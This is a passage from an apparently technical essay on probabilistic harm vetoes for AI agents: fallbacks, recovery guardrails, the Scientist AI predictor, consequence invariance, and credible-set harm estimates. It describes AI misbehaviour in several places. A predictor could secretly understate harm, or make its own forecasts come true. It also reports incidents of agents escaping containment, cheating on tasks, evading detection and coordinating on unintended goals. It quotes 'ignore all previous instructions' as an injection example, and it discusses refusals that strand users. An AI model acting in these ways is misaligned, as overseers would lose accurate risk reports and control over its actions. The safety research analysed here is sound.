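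The baseline also moves as the system acts, because the rule compares each release with withholding only that release. Ten steps that each add 0.23 would raise the probability of harm from 30% to about 81%, even though no step reaches θ = 1. The paper sets a second limit for the whole deployment, measured against a system that always abstains. Builders have to check that limit separately.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

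Abstaining always has an excess of zero, however dangerous it is, so the excess rule makes sense only if abstaining is safe. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and the chance of a crash is 95% if the system does nothing, 10% if it brakes, and 90% if it swerves into oncoming traffic. Swerving has an excess of −0.05 compared with doing nothing, so the excess rule allows it. An absolute limit of 2% is too strict here, because it rejects braking as well as swerving. If the fallback is to do nothing, the car then has a 95% chance of crashing.

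Researchers who design penalties for side effects have also run into this problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Because the crash is the baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a baseline like this is hard to define for tasks in general.

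*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) suggests that experts could write a baseline policy known to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. It calls safe baselines for continuous-control tasks an open problem.

Changing the definition of harm only partly helps. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the system steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less severely than hitting the other car would have. If the default is no injury, steering into the fence harms Bob, so a veto on harm would block it. Beckers and colleagues also define *strict harm*, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse, so a veto on strict harm would let the car steer into the fence.

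Bob objects that he could have avoided both collisions if the system had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the options makes hitting the fence a strict harm after all. The verdict depends on which alternatives the builder includes, and the excess rule includes only one.

### Replacing refusal with a recovery action

A guardrail can also substitute a safer action for the one it rejects. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained one to do this, using an idea from control engineering. They start with a margin that measures the distance from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. A negative margin means failure. The value of a situation is then

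V = max over policies ( min over time ( margin ) )

or the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

The monitor estimates this value for each proposed action. If the value is positive, the action runs. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value. A single small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, both evaluates the proposed actions and chooses the replacements, after training in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). Its output is an estimated value rather than a probability of harm, so this isn't strictly a probability veto, but it addresses the same problem of what to do after a rejection.

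In the driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed and can only steer, so it can't stop. The guardrail reads a text description of the scene. When the guardrail drove by itself, it did much better than general-purpose language models without special training for the task.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that knows the exact state of the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
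| Trained guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues first posted the work in October 2025, so the comparison says little about the newest models.

The guardrail was weaker as a monitor than as a driver. It wrongly blocked only about 1% of the actions from which the best available policy could have recovered, but it missed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues attribute these misses to the monitor overestimating what the recovery policy can do.

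They then used the guardrail with three other language models that were driving, and compared it with a monitor that could only end the simulation. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could end the simulation before a crash, which no real car can do. It didn't raise the share of trips that reached the goal. The trained guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models.

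Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stopping monitor did not substantially improve results, even when that policy drove well by itself. The monitor predicted only whether the next step would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover. H therefore has to cover a period long enough for the fallback to work.

Detecting a hazard early isn't enough to prevent a collision either. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models in simulation and found that the presence of a hazard was almost perfectly decodable well before the planned path changed in response. In 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision with a stopped car, the model still hit the car 54.2% of the time. Added guidance reduced this to zero.

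In the e-commerce simulation, an agent starts with a shopping cart that exceeds a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. Doing nothing fails here as well. In one example, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89. An untrained Llama model removed several cheap items first and ended at $118.98, while the guardrail ended at $40.94. The guardrail and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded on seven of the eight starting carts, and the three Llama models succeeded on four or five. With so few carts, the result shows only that the method can work outside driving.

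In a third simulation, the guardrail is closer to an AI assistant because it can only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the share of successful trips from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail received the correct steering action in its prompt, so the simulation tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

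A recovery policy also reintroduces some of what a veto was meant to avoid. It learns from the consequences of its actions, which the Scientist AI design forbids for the predictor, and it picks the action with the best safety score, which is an argmax. The search has little room to exploit an error in the score when there are three steering options, but far more when it can produce free text or code. A builder who wants a predictor without goals should therefore keep the recovery policy outside it and treat the policy's suggestions like those of any other proposer. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe, which many tasks lack, and that they train each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure.

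### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is the easiest fallback to build and audit, and it gives the proposer no second chance. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risky tasks, classified every refusal as safe but some requests for clarification or confirmation as unsafe. It also found that when a task could be done safely, models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models (models anyone can download).

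*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) disputes that refusing is safe, because it can leave the user stranded. It argues that an agent usually needs a limit on the scope of the action, such as permission to delete files in one folder only, whereas refusal reduces that scope to nothing. The two papers partly disagree because the second counts an unfinished task as a safety failure. If an unfinished task can hurt someone, that harm belongs in H.

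A default action, such as pulling over, undoing a half-finished database change, or restoring the last saved version, suits systems that cannot simply stop. People can test it in advance, and it works without the proposer's cooperation. However, it has to be safe in every situation where a rejection may occur, which is difficult for a single action. It also has to be exempt from the veto, or the system could reject it and have no action left. A short list of defaults is more flexible, and choosing the one with the lowest estimated harm adds little selection pressure.

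Letting the agent retry keeps the task going, which matters when many rejected actions are harmless or easy to correct. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail blocks an action and returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another from the same state. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent choose between giving up and revising the action, and the guardrail checks any revision. But each retry is another chance for a harmful action to pass, and the explanation may help the agent find one that does.

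Asking a person makes the most sense when they have information that the predictor lacks. An administrator may know whether anyone still uses a folder, or what a rule's writers meant by "needs". But people are slow, and if most alarms are false, they may start approving everything.

Builders can combine fallbacks so that one takes over when another fails. Beckers and colleagues describe a standard for self-driving cars that gives the driver ten seconds to take control. If the driver doesn't react, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. The disk-space agent could retry once, then ask the administrator, and wait if nobody answers. Once the disk is about to fill up, waiting is no longer safe, so the last step should be an action the administrator has approved in advance, such as moving old log files to other storage.

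## Training a predictor that has no stake in its answers

These fallbacks start only when the predictor's estimate of harm is above the threshold, so a predictor that understates harm bypasses them all. Ordinary errors are scattered across all kinds of actions, but a predictor with a stake in the outcome would make its errors on the few actions that serve its aim and could be accurate about everything else.

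A predictor could have a stake in its answers and its track record would hardly show it. If it answers 10,000 questions and understates the risk by 50 percentage points on one of them, its average forecast falls by only 0.005 percentage points, which no calibration test would detect.

A predictor can have an incentive to understate harm without any elaborate plan. Suppose engineers reward it whenever users are satisfied with the agent it guards. Users notice a blocked task immediately but may not miss a deleted folder for months, so low estimates earn more reward than accurate ones. LawZero blames this kind of training for sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. Learning to imitate human text may also give a predictor such an incentive. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people write to persuade, entertain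 or coordinate, so a model trained on their text learns how agents pursue goals as well as facts about the world.

AI agents already show unintended goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. If a veto relied on a model trained in a similar way, that model might have the same problem it was meant to catch. The 2026 Scientist AI paper therefore changes the training data, the target the predictor learns to approximate, and the signals that are allowed to influence its training.

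### Recording who said what

Before training, an automated process called *contextualization* sorts text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements count as factual observations. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025.

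Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. A model trained to continue text would repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make it more likely to do so. A predictor trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

The agent's own claims may matter most for a veto. Suppose an agent writes "nobody uses this folder" in its log and then proposes to delete the folder. The deletion looks harmless if the predictor takes the sentence as fact, but a predictor that treats it as a communication act counts it only as evidence that the folder is unused. If the agent would write the sentence 95% of the time when the folder is unused and 60% of the time when somebody uses it, a prior of 50% that the folder is unused rises only to 61%.

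The predictor treats the truth of the claim as a *latent variable*, which it never observes but estimates because it helps explain what it does observe. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations for each record, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. When the record is "A wrote X", the Explainer must include "X is true" as one of the explanations. This trains the predictor to judge facts in fields where nearly all the data are claims. Without this training, the predictor might answer a question about a deletion with whatever people usually say about deletions.

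Bengio and colleagues expect these factual variables to dominate, because one fact can explain thousands of statements about it. But they treat this as a premise that needs testing, and suggest checking whether the predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X". They also limit their claim of accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false, so if the description of a harm event contains a word like "unacceptable", people first have to decide what makes a loss unacceptable.

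### The posterior as the target

The predictor Q learns to approximate P_n, the posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. Its training objective J is zero only if Q gives the same probability as P_n for every question, and positive otherwise.

The posterior depends only on the prior and the data. Misleading data can make it wrong, but it has no separate rule for deciding what to report, so its errors aren't aimed at a goal. Bengio and colleagues call it honest in this sense.

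No computer can calculate the exact posterior over so many theories, so much depends on how closely Q approximates it. For a veto, the dangerous error is a low estimate where the posterior is high. The paper's condition of *epistemic caution* counts a failure whenever Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ, and applies a similar test near certainty. With ρ = 4%, failures include every estimate below 2% for an action whose posterior risk is above 4%. A veto with a 2% threshold would allow such an action.

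Bengio and colleagues argue that such failures become rare with enough training. Their proof assumes that Q converges to P_n on the questions it receives in use, from which the result follows in a few lines. The proof does not settle the harder question of whether real training converges in this way.

### No reward for consequences

LawZero illustrates the remaining danger with a footballer who must predict his own team's result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. A predictor whose answers affect the world can do the same if its training rewards forecasts that come true after release.

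Under consequence invariance, no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's released answers. This applies to the objective, updates to the network and the choice among saved versions. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, which is necessary for vetoing harmful actions. Events after release can also be included as ordinary records in the data for a later training run.

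Suppose the veto allowed a deletion with an estimated 1% chance of harm, and a customer lost data. The requirement allows engineers to add the loss to the next dataset, but not to try two versions of the predictor on customers and keep the one that led to fewer losses. That would select predictors for their effects regardless of how they achieved them, even though it sounds like the safer choice. The requirement also covers only the training process. If companies prefer to buy predictors that rarely interrupt their agents, predictors that give low estimates will sell better.

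Bengio and colleagues explain the formal version with a random walk. A marker moves one step left or right each turn along a line of whole numbers. The predictor outputs a probability that the next step will be to the right, and that becomes the actual probability, except that anything above 75% counts as 75% and anything below 25% counts as 25%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore correct.

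Suppose the predictor announces 75% when the marker is to the left of +10, 25% when it is to the right, and 50% when it is at +10. In the long run, the marker spends about 93% of its time within two steps of +10. If the predictor always announced 50%, the marker would typically be about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 turns. Every forecast is accurate in both cases, so no test of accuracy could detect that the first predictor is steering the marker.

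If training scored the forecasts after release, it would reward the predictor for steering events. The usual logarithmic penalty averages 0.69 for an event with a probability of 50% and 0.56 for one with a probability of 75%, because the second event is easier to predict.

Consequence invariance rules out this strategy by symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

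Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. In other words, swapping equally likely futures in the question must not change the answer. In the random walk, σ can swap left and right. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast at position z exceeds 50%, invariance then requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

Steering towards +10 requires a push to the right at both −5 and +5. An invariant predictor cannot do this, because if it pushes to the right at −5, it must push equally to the left at +5. The posterior is always invariant, since it depends only on the prior and past data, which σ does not change.

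Bengio and colleagues note that an invariant predictor can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, which they call a critical caveat but do not analyse. The disk-space agent may have few useful symmetries. Losing the files and keeping them have different probabilities, so no permitted relabelling can simply swap the two.

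Bengio and colleagues also ask for invariance in the training process rather than in the resulting predictor, because a partly trained network makes all kinds of lopsided errors. They admit that this property is hard to certify from behaviour alone. They hope engineers can write an objective that has it by construction. Auditors would then check the training code more than the predictor's answers.

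### Forecasts that change their own outcome

When a veto blocks an action, it changes the outcome being predicted. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that an agent's proposal to delete files will end in data loss, and the veto blocks the proposal if the estimate is above a threshold C of 2%. If the estimate is 20%, the veto blocks the deletion and only the 0.1% risk of waiting remains, so the estimate is wrong. An estimate of 0.1% is also wrong, because the veto then allows the deletion and the risk is 20%. No other estimate is correct either, since the risk is always 0.1% or 20%.

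The solution is to ask how likely the loss would be if the deletion ran, regardless of whether it is vetoed. The answer is then 20% in either case. In causal models, this condition is written as do(delete).

The design treats the predictor's own answers in the same way. During training, the predictor has to say how likely an event would be if the system released a certain forecast q, and no training signal flows back through the released forecast. A forecast is self-consistent, like the two bank forecasts discussed earlier, if

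q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Some questions have several self-consistent values. In the July 2026 paper, the scaffold may choose the safest one, whereas in March Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the least committal forecast of the future. If no value is self-consistent, the scaffold can release one with roughly the smallest mismatch.

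Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The system releases at most one forecast each time, so nobody sees what a different forecast would have caused. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. A veto adds another difficulty because the actions it blocks never run, so later datasets contain no outcomes for the actions predicted to be most dangerous.

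### The theorem

Even without a bad incentive, training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches the posterior. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this.

A predictor is *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. The posterior gives the probability of H in both cases. A *loss band* is a group of predictors with nearly the same J, meaning they are about equally far from the posterior overall.

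Training begins with a network whose weights are random. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band under this random start. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. The theorem states that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove it, split the probability by loss band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band)

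The last factor is at most C_bad times the dangerous share at the random start, and that share is at most R_shell. The band probabilities add up to one, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

If one predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. If training can multiply the share by a million, the limit is 100%, which provides no assurance of safety.

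The proof is routine, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem only needs C_bad to be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many bands. The result is useful only if the product is small, and that depends mostly on C_bad. Plausibly, few random networks behave in a coordinated, harmful way, but training finds networks so accurate that random draws would practically never produce one. C_bad measures how much training also favours dangerous networks among equally accurate ones. Consequence invariance removes one reason training might do so, but does not quantify the accidental reasons.

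Nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. To measure R_shell in the band that matters, researchers would have to draw random networks until many were as accurate as a trained one. They could instead search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues note that the claim could still be false if the search found none.

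An appendix offers a weaker result for readers who doubt the premise about C_bad. With unlimited training, Q approaches P_n, and the system becomes as safe as a veto that uses the posterior itself. This result does not cover a predictor trained for a limited time, and it assumes that the posterior's own veto would keep the whole deployment within A_safe.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To illustrate how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing it would take a long series of replies that each leave a user slightly more vulnerable. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, the predictor would have to let through 10,000 harmful replies for H to occur. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes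 all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call this an independence heuristic. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the result is tiny almost entirely because the calculation does assume it. Each single error has the same 1% chance in every row of the table.

| Independent causes of the 10,000 errors | Share of predictors that make all of them |
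|---|---|
| 10,000, one for each reply | 10^−20,000 |
| 100, one for each user | 10^−200 |
| 10, one for each type of reply | 10^−20 |
| 1, a single misconception | 1% |

A single misconception could easily have this effect. Suppose the predictor has learned that telling users "I'm the only one who really understands you" is a form of emotional support. It would then pass every reply that draws a user away from friends and family, for all 100 users, without any hidden plan. Neural networks tend to make related errors together because the same weights produce every answer. The Scientist AI design relies on this for the predictor to learn one underlying fact and apply it in thousands of contexts, and an underlying error would spread in the same way.

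Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors raise J and so tend to move a predictor into a different loss band. They also require harm questions to make up at least a fixed share of training. How much these measures help depends on how broad the misconception is. Suppose 1% of training questions are about harm, and the misconception affects 1% of those, making the predictor return 1% where the posterior gives 20%. Under the usual logarithmic measure, each of these errors adds 0.43 to the loss on that question, but the average loss over all training questions rises by only 0.00004. The predictor could easily be in the same band as one without the misconception.

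That calculation also assumes that the data contradict the misconception. If the dataset contains no cases in which months of flattering messages did damage, the posterior itself may assign them a low probability of harm. A predictor that matches the posterior then has a J of zero. Because the definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's probabilities, that predictor counts as safe under the theorem.

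The appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's deviations from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. The predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large part of its deviation falls on the questions relevant to H. Random directions in a large space almost never do this. With 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant, the relevant ones receive 1% of the squared deviation on average, and the chance that they receive at least 10% is below 10^−154. With 100 dimensions and one relevant, it is about 0.13%. (The formula printed in the appendix gives 0.07% for the second case, which is too low for an upper limit. Two terms appear to be in the wrong order, though correcting them doesn't change the general picture.)

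The rarity therefore depends on how many ways the errors can vary independently, and a shared misconception reduces that number. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent in their bound can shrink sharply if the harmful errors lie along directions in which many equally accurate predictors differ.

### Goals that training did not reward

Training might also produce a goal-directed predictor even though nothing rewarded it for having goals. The forum discussion *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that consequentialists, meaning systems that choose actions by their expected results, are good at many different problems, so the model that best predicts the data may well be one. The reply in the same discussion is that engineers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, which doesn't give a predictor the task of making the world match its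 forecasts.

The two positions are compatible. A network that predicts a chess champion's moves needs some way to work out good moves, but it can have one without pursuing any goal of its own. This becomes dangerous if the same mechanism starts to influence the harm estimates.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the source of the bad estimates doesn't matter, because even a predictor with an inner goal would have to understate harm in a coordinated way, and such patterns are rare in every loss band. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. But accurate predictors are too, and training still produces them, so rarity alone doesn't rule out training an agentic one.

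Comparing only predictors in the same loss band partly answers this, because the question becomes how many equally accurate predictors are dangerous. But it does not show which ones training reaches. If planning machinery helps a network learn faster, training may arrive at goal-directed predictors far more often than their share of the band would suggest, and C_bad would be large. The paper proposes testing whether anything visible to the training process, such as the gradients, reveals which predictors with matching losses behave dangerously.

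An inner goal could also affect a network's answers only on questions absent from training. J is an average over a distribution of questions, but engineers can measure the loss only on a finite sample. A network that is accurate on the sample but understates harm in situations that first arise after release has the same measured loss as one that is accurate in both. The paper does not cover corrections for finite samples.

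### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A network may represent a danger internally and still not report it. Researchers call the task of getting such information out *eliciting latent knowledge*, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. The design partly solves this by having the Explainer state its reasons in ordinary language that people can read. The predictor gives each reason a probability, which feeds into the final estimate. A reason that sounds plausible but doesn't support the estimate creates an inconsistency, which J penalizes.

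Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only what the system can put into words. According to the more limited claim in the summary of his talk, the predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie. When a veto is meant to stop rare harms, withholding can be as bad as lying. Suppose compressing a log file loses data 0.5% of the time, but the network has detected that a program is writing to this file, which raises the risk to 30%. If that information doesn't affect the answer, the predictor returns 0.5% and the veto allows the compression, whereas an uncertain answer such as 15% would have blocked it.

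If the posterior risk is 30%, a predicted risk of 0.5% is a failure of epistemic caution. Such failures become rare if training converges as the paper assumes, but a builder cannot tell from the 0.5% alone whether it is one of them.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem does not cover single honest mistakes, and it also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the posterior itself dangerous.

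Bengio told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the guarantee covers only what the AI does on its own because of unintended goals. It doesn't cover misuse, and somebody who wanted to cause harm could remove the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues would forbid the public from asking the predictor what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. A veto can't work under that restriction, because whether an action leads to harm often depends on what people do next. A predictor used for vetoes therefore has to answer questions that would be forbidden in public use, and its builders have to control who can ask them.

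The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial queries. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help, because the system treats "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words. They leave a full treatment of such queries, and of deployments where several predictors interact, to future work. A proposer that adapts its actions to the veto is another problem.

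The argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor either. Bengio told Wiblin that he had found a way to build agents with the same kind of guarantee, by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. When the paper appeared in July, LawZero still described such agents as current research. An agent that took the action with the highest probability would be using argmax again.

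The theorem has received little independent scrutiny. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique written before the theorem appeared, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. No independent estimate of C_bad or R_shell, and no experimental test of the premises behind them, seems to have appeared since July 2026. In a modest but useful experiment, researchers could train many small predictors from different random starts, select those with nearly equal losses, and compare their errors on harm questions. If the same false passes kept occurring together, that would be evidence against the independence assumption behind the figure of 10^−20,000.

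## Estimating harm when several theories fit the data

Even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly has to turn several theories into one estimate of harm. The obvious way is to average them. But the average can be low because the likeliest theory is reassuring, even if a less likely theory is true and puts the risk at 60%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for estimates that are unlikely to fall below the true risk, although nobody knows which theory is true. (The conference version appeared in July 2025.)

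Suppose each member of a committee has a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, whereas using the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm ensures that the estimate is never too low. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the veto rule needs a mathematical threshold for how implausible a theory must be before it can be ignored.

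### Three estimates for one action

In the disk-space example, compressing files had an estimated 1.69% risk of losing data. That figure could come from three theories about the files.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm if the agent compresses | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: no program uses the files | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Reader: a program reads them and may fail on compressed files | 0.08 | 5% | 0.0040 |
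| Writer: a program is writing to them now | 0.02 | 60% | 0.0120 |

The *average* is the sum of the last column, 0.0169, so the action passes a veto at C = 2%.

The *product rule* finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. Here that is the writer theory, so the estimate is 60% and the veto rejects the action.

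The *credible-set rule* uses the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible enough. It ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps a theory if

P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of this theory and all likelier ones)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder chooses. The idle theory always qualifies. The reader theory qualifies if 0.08 is at least α × 0.98, which means α can be at most about 0.082. The writer theory qualifies if α is at most 0.02.

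| α | Theories in the credible set | Estimate | Veto at C = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | idle | 0.1% | allows |
| 0.05 | idle, reader | 5% | rejects |
| 0.01 | idle, reader, writer | 60% | rejects |

Using a credible set can make a veto less cautious than averaging over the theories would. At α = 0.5, the set includes only the theory that predicts the least harm, so its estimate is lower than the average.

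The average is the right figure for expected losses across many servers with the same evidence. But if a program is writing to the files on a given server, the average understates the risk there by a factor of about 35, and will again tomorrow unless new data arrive.

### Why the product rule works with enough data

The guarantee for the product rule assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. If the true theory also has a prior above zero and no two theories are identical, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. With probability 1, the true theory always has the highest posterior after some finite number of observations.

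From that point on, the product rule cannot underestimate the risk. Write τ* for the true theory, τ̃ for the theory that the rule picks, P for the posterior and h for the probability of harm. Then

P(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*)  and  P(τ*) ≥ P(τ̃)

The first inequality holds because the rule picks the largest product, and the second because the true theory now has the highest posterior. If τ̃ has the larger product but not the larger posterior, its harm probability must be at least as high as the true theory's.

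Before N, raising one theory's estimate of harm can make the product rule more lenient, which is a bad property for a safety check. Suppose the idle theory's estimate of the risk of compressing were 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Its product would be 0.0135, more than the writer theory's 0.012, so the rule would select the idle theory. The rule's estimate would then fall from 60% to 1.5%, and the compression would pass. The average would rise to 2.95%, and a veto based on it would reject the compression.

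Nobody knows how large N is. The evidence for the true theory over a rival grows at an average rate equal to the relative entropy between them, a measure of how differently they predict the data. This rate is very low when the theories disagree only about a rare harm. For example, the true theory might give each observation a 1 in 500 chance of showing a loss, while a rival gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the rival starts out a thousand times as likely, it typically takes about 18,000 observations for the true theory to become as likely as the rival.

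The i.i.d. assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, and people change how they use a server.

### Why the credible set works without independent data

The credible-set rule has a guarantee that does not need independent data. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the credible set at every moment. The highest harm probability in the set is then never below the true risk. Here δ is the chance of failure that the builder is willing to accept.

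The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average. The earlier example of the folder called "old" illustrates this. Suppose the folder really is in use, and both theories start at one half, so W is 2. There is a 40% chance that the access log shows someone opened the folder, which raises the posterior of "in use" to 80% and lowers W to 1.25. Otherwise the posterior falls to 40% and W rises to 2.5. The average is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2, the same as W's starting value.

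Ville's inequality applies to quantities like W. If a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding the share, it is unlikely to multiply in value.

If k = 1/δ, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. In the folder example, δ is 10% and the prior of "in use" is 50%, so if the folder is in use, the chance that the posterior of "in use" ever falls below 5% is at most 10%. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, its posterior always stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true theory passes the membership test, because the total posterior on the right-hand side of the test is at most 1.

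The guarantee covers all moments and all actions at once, which matters when a proposer searches through many actions. In the earlier calculation, each harmful action had its own 2% chance of passing, so comparing more actions made it more likely that one got through. Here, as long as the true theory is in the set, no action with a true risk above C can pass, however many actions the proposer compares. The chance that any such action ever passes is at most δ. The proposer can still look for valuable actions with a true risk just below C, and that risk adds up over many actions.

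This largely addresses the concern about maximizing over the permitted actions if the veto computes everything exactly. A learned approximation lacks the same protection because it may have errors that a proposer can find.

Bengio and colleagues show that the limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall is tight. In one version of their example, the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a 5% chance. A rival theory predicts that observation with certainty, and both theories make the same predictions afterward. If the observation occurs, which happens 5% of the time, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.05% and stays there because no later data can distinguish the two.

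The product rule also has a version for data that are not independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most the largest value of posterior × harm, divided by (δ × the true theory's prior). If the three theories about the files have equal priors and δ is 5%, the limit is 0.012 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 72%. If the true theory's prior is one in a thousand, the limit is 240, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The credible-set rule never gives more than 100%, but small priors cause problems for it too.

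### What the guarantee costs

To set α, a builder needs to know the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. The same problem arises in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced the credible set for a program that learns by imitating a demonstrator. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in its set assigns to it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the program takes the first action 50% of the time, the second 30%, and queries the demonstrator the other 20%. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior, which the programmers have to estimate.

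The table gives the limit on α for δ = 5%.

| Prior of the true theory | α must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00000005 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² |

If the three theories about the files started with equal priors, α has to be below 0.017. The set then includes all three, and the guaranteed estimate for compressing is 60%. Choosing α = 0.05 would lower that estimate to 5%, but the guarantee would allow a failure chance of just over 15%. At α = 0.5 there is no guarantee, because δ would have to be above 1.

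Detailed theories normally have priors like the one in the last row. A common choice of prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory that takes 100 bits starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A full theory of what happens on a company's servers would take far more than 100 bits.

With α this small, the credible set also includes very odd theories. One such theory might agree with the idle theory about everything so far, but add that compressing files on a Thursday destroys the archive. If nobody has compressed files on a Thursday, the two theories fit the data equally well. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the odd theory has about a millionth of the idle theory's probability. That is enough to put it in the set at α = 0.00000005, so the veto blocks every compression on a Thursday. Only a harmless compression on a Thursday could refute the theory, and the veto prevents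 that.

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful, so more data of the usual kind don't help. The remedies involve accepting a weaker guarantee or bringing in people who can show which actions are safe, and they should be considered together with the choice of threshold.

A smaller α also means more theories to check. The set is always finite, and its maximum size follows from the membership test. If the likeliest theory has a posterior of 0.9, the set contains at most 11 theories at α = 0.01 and at most about ten million at α = 10⁻⁸.

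### The exploding bandit

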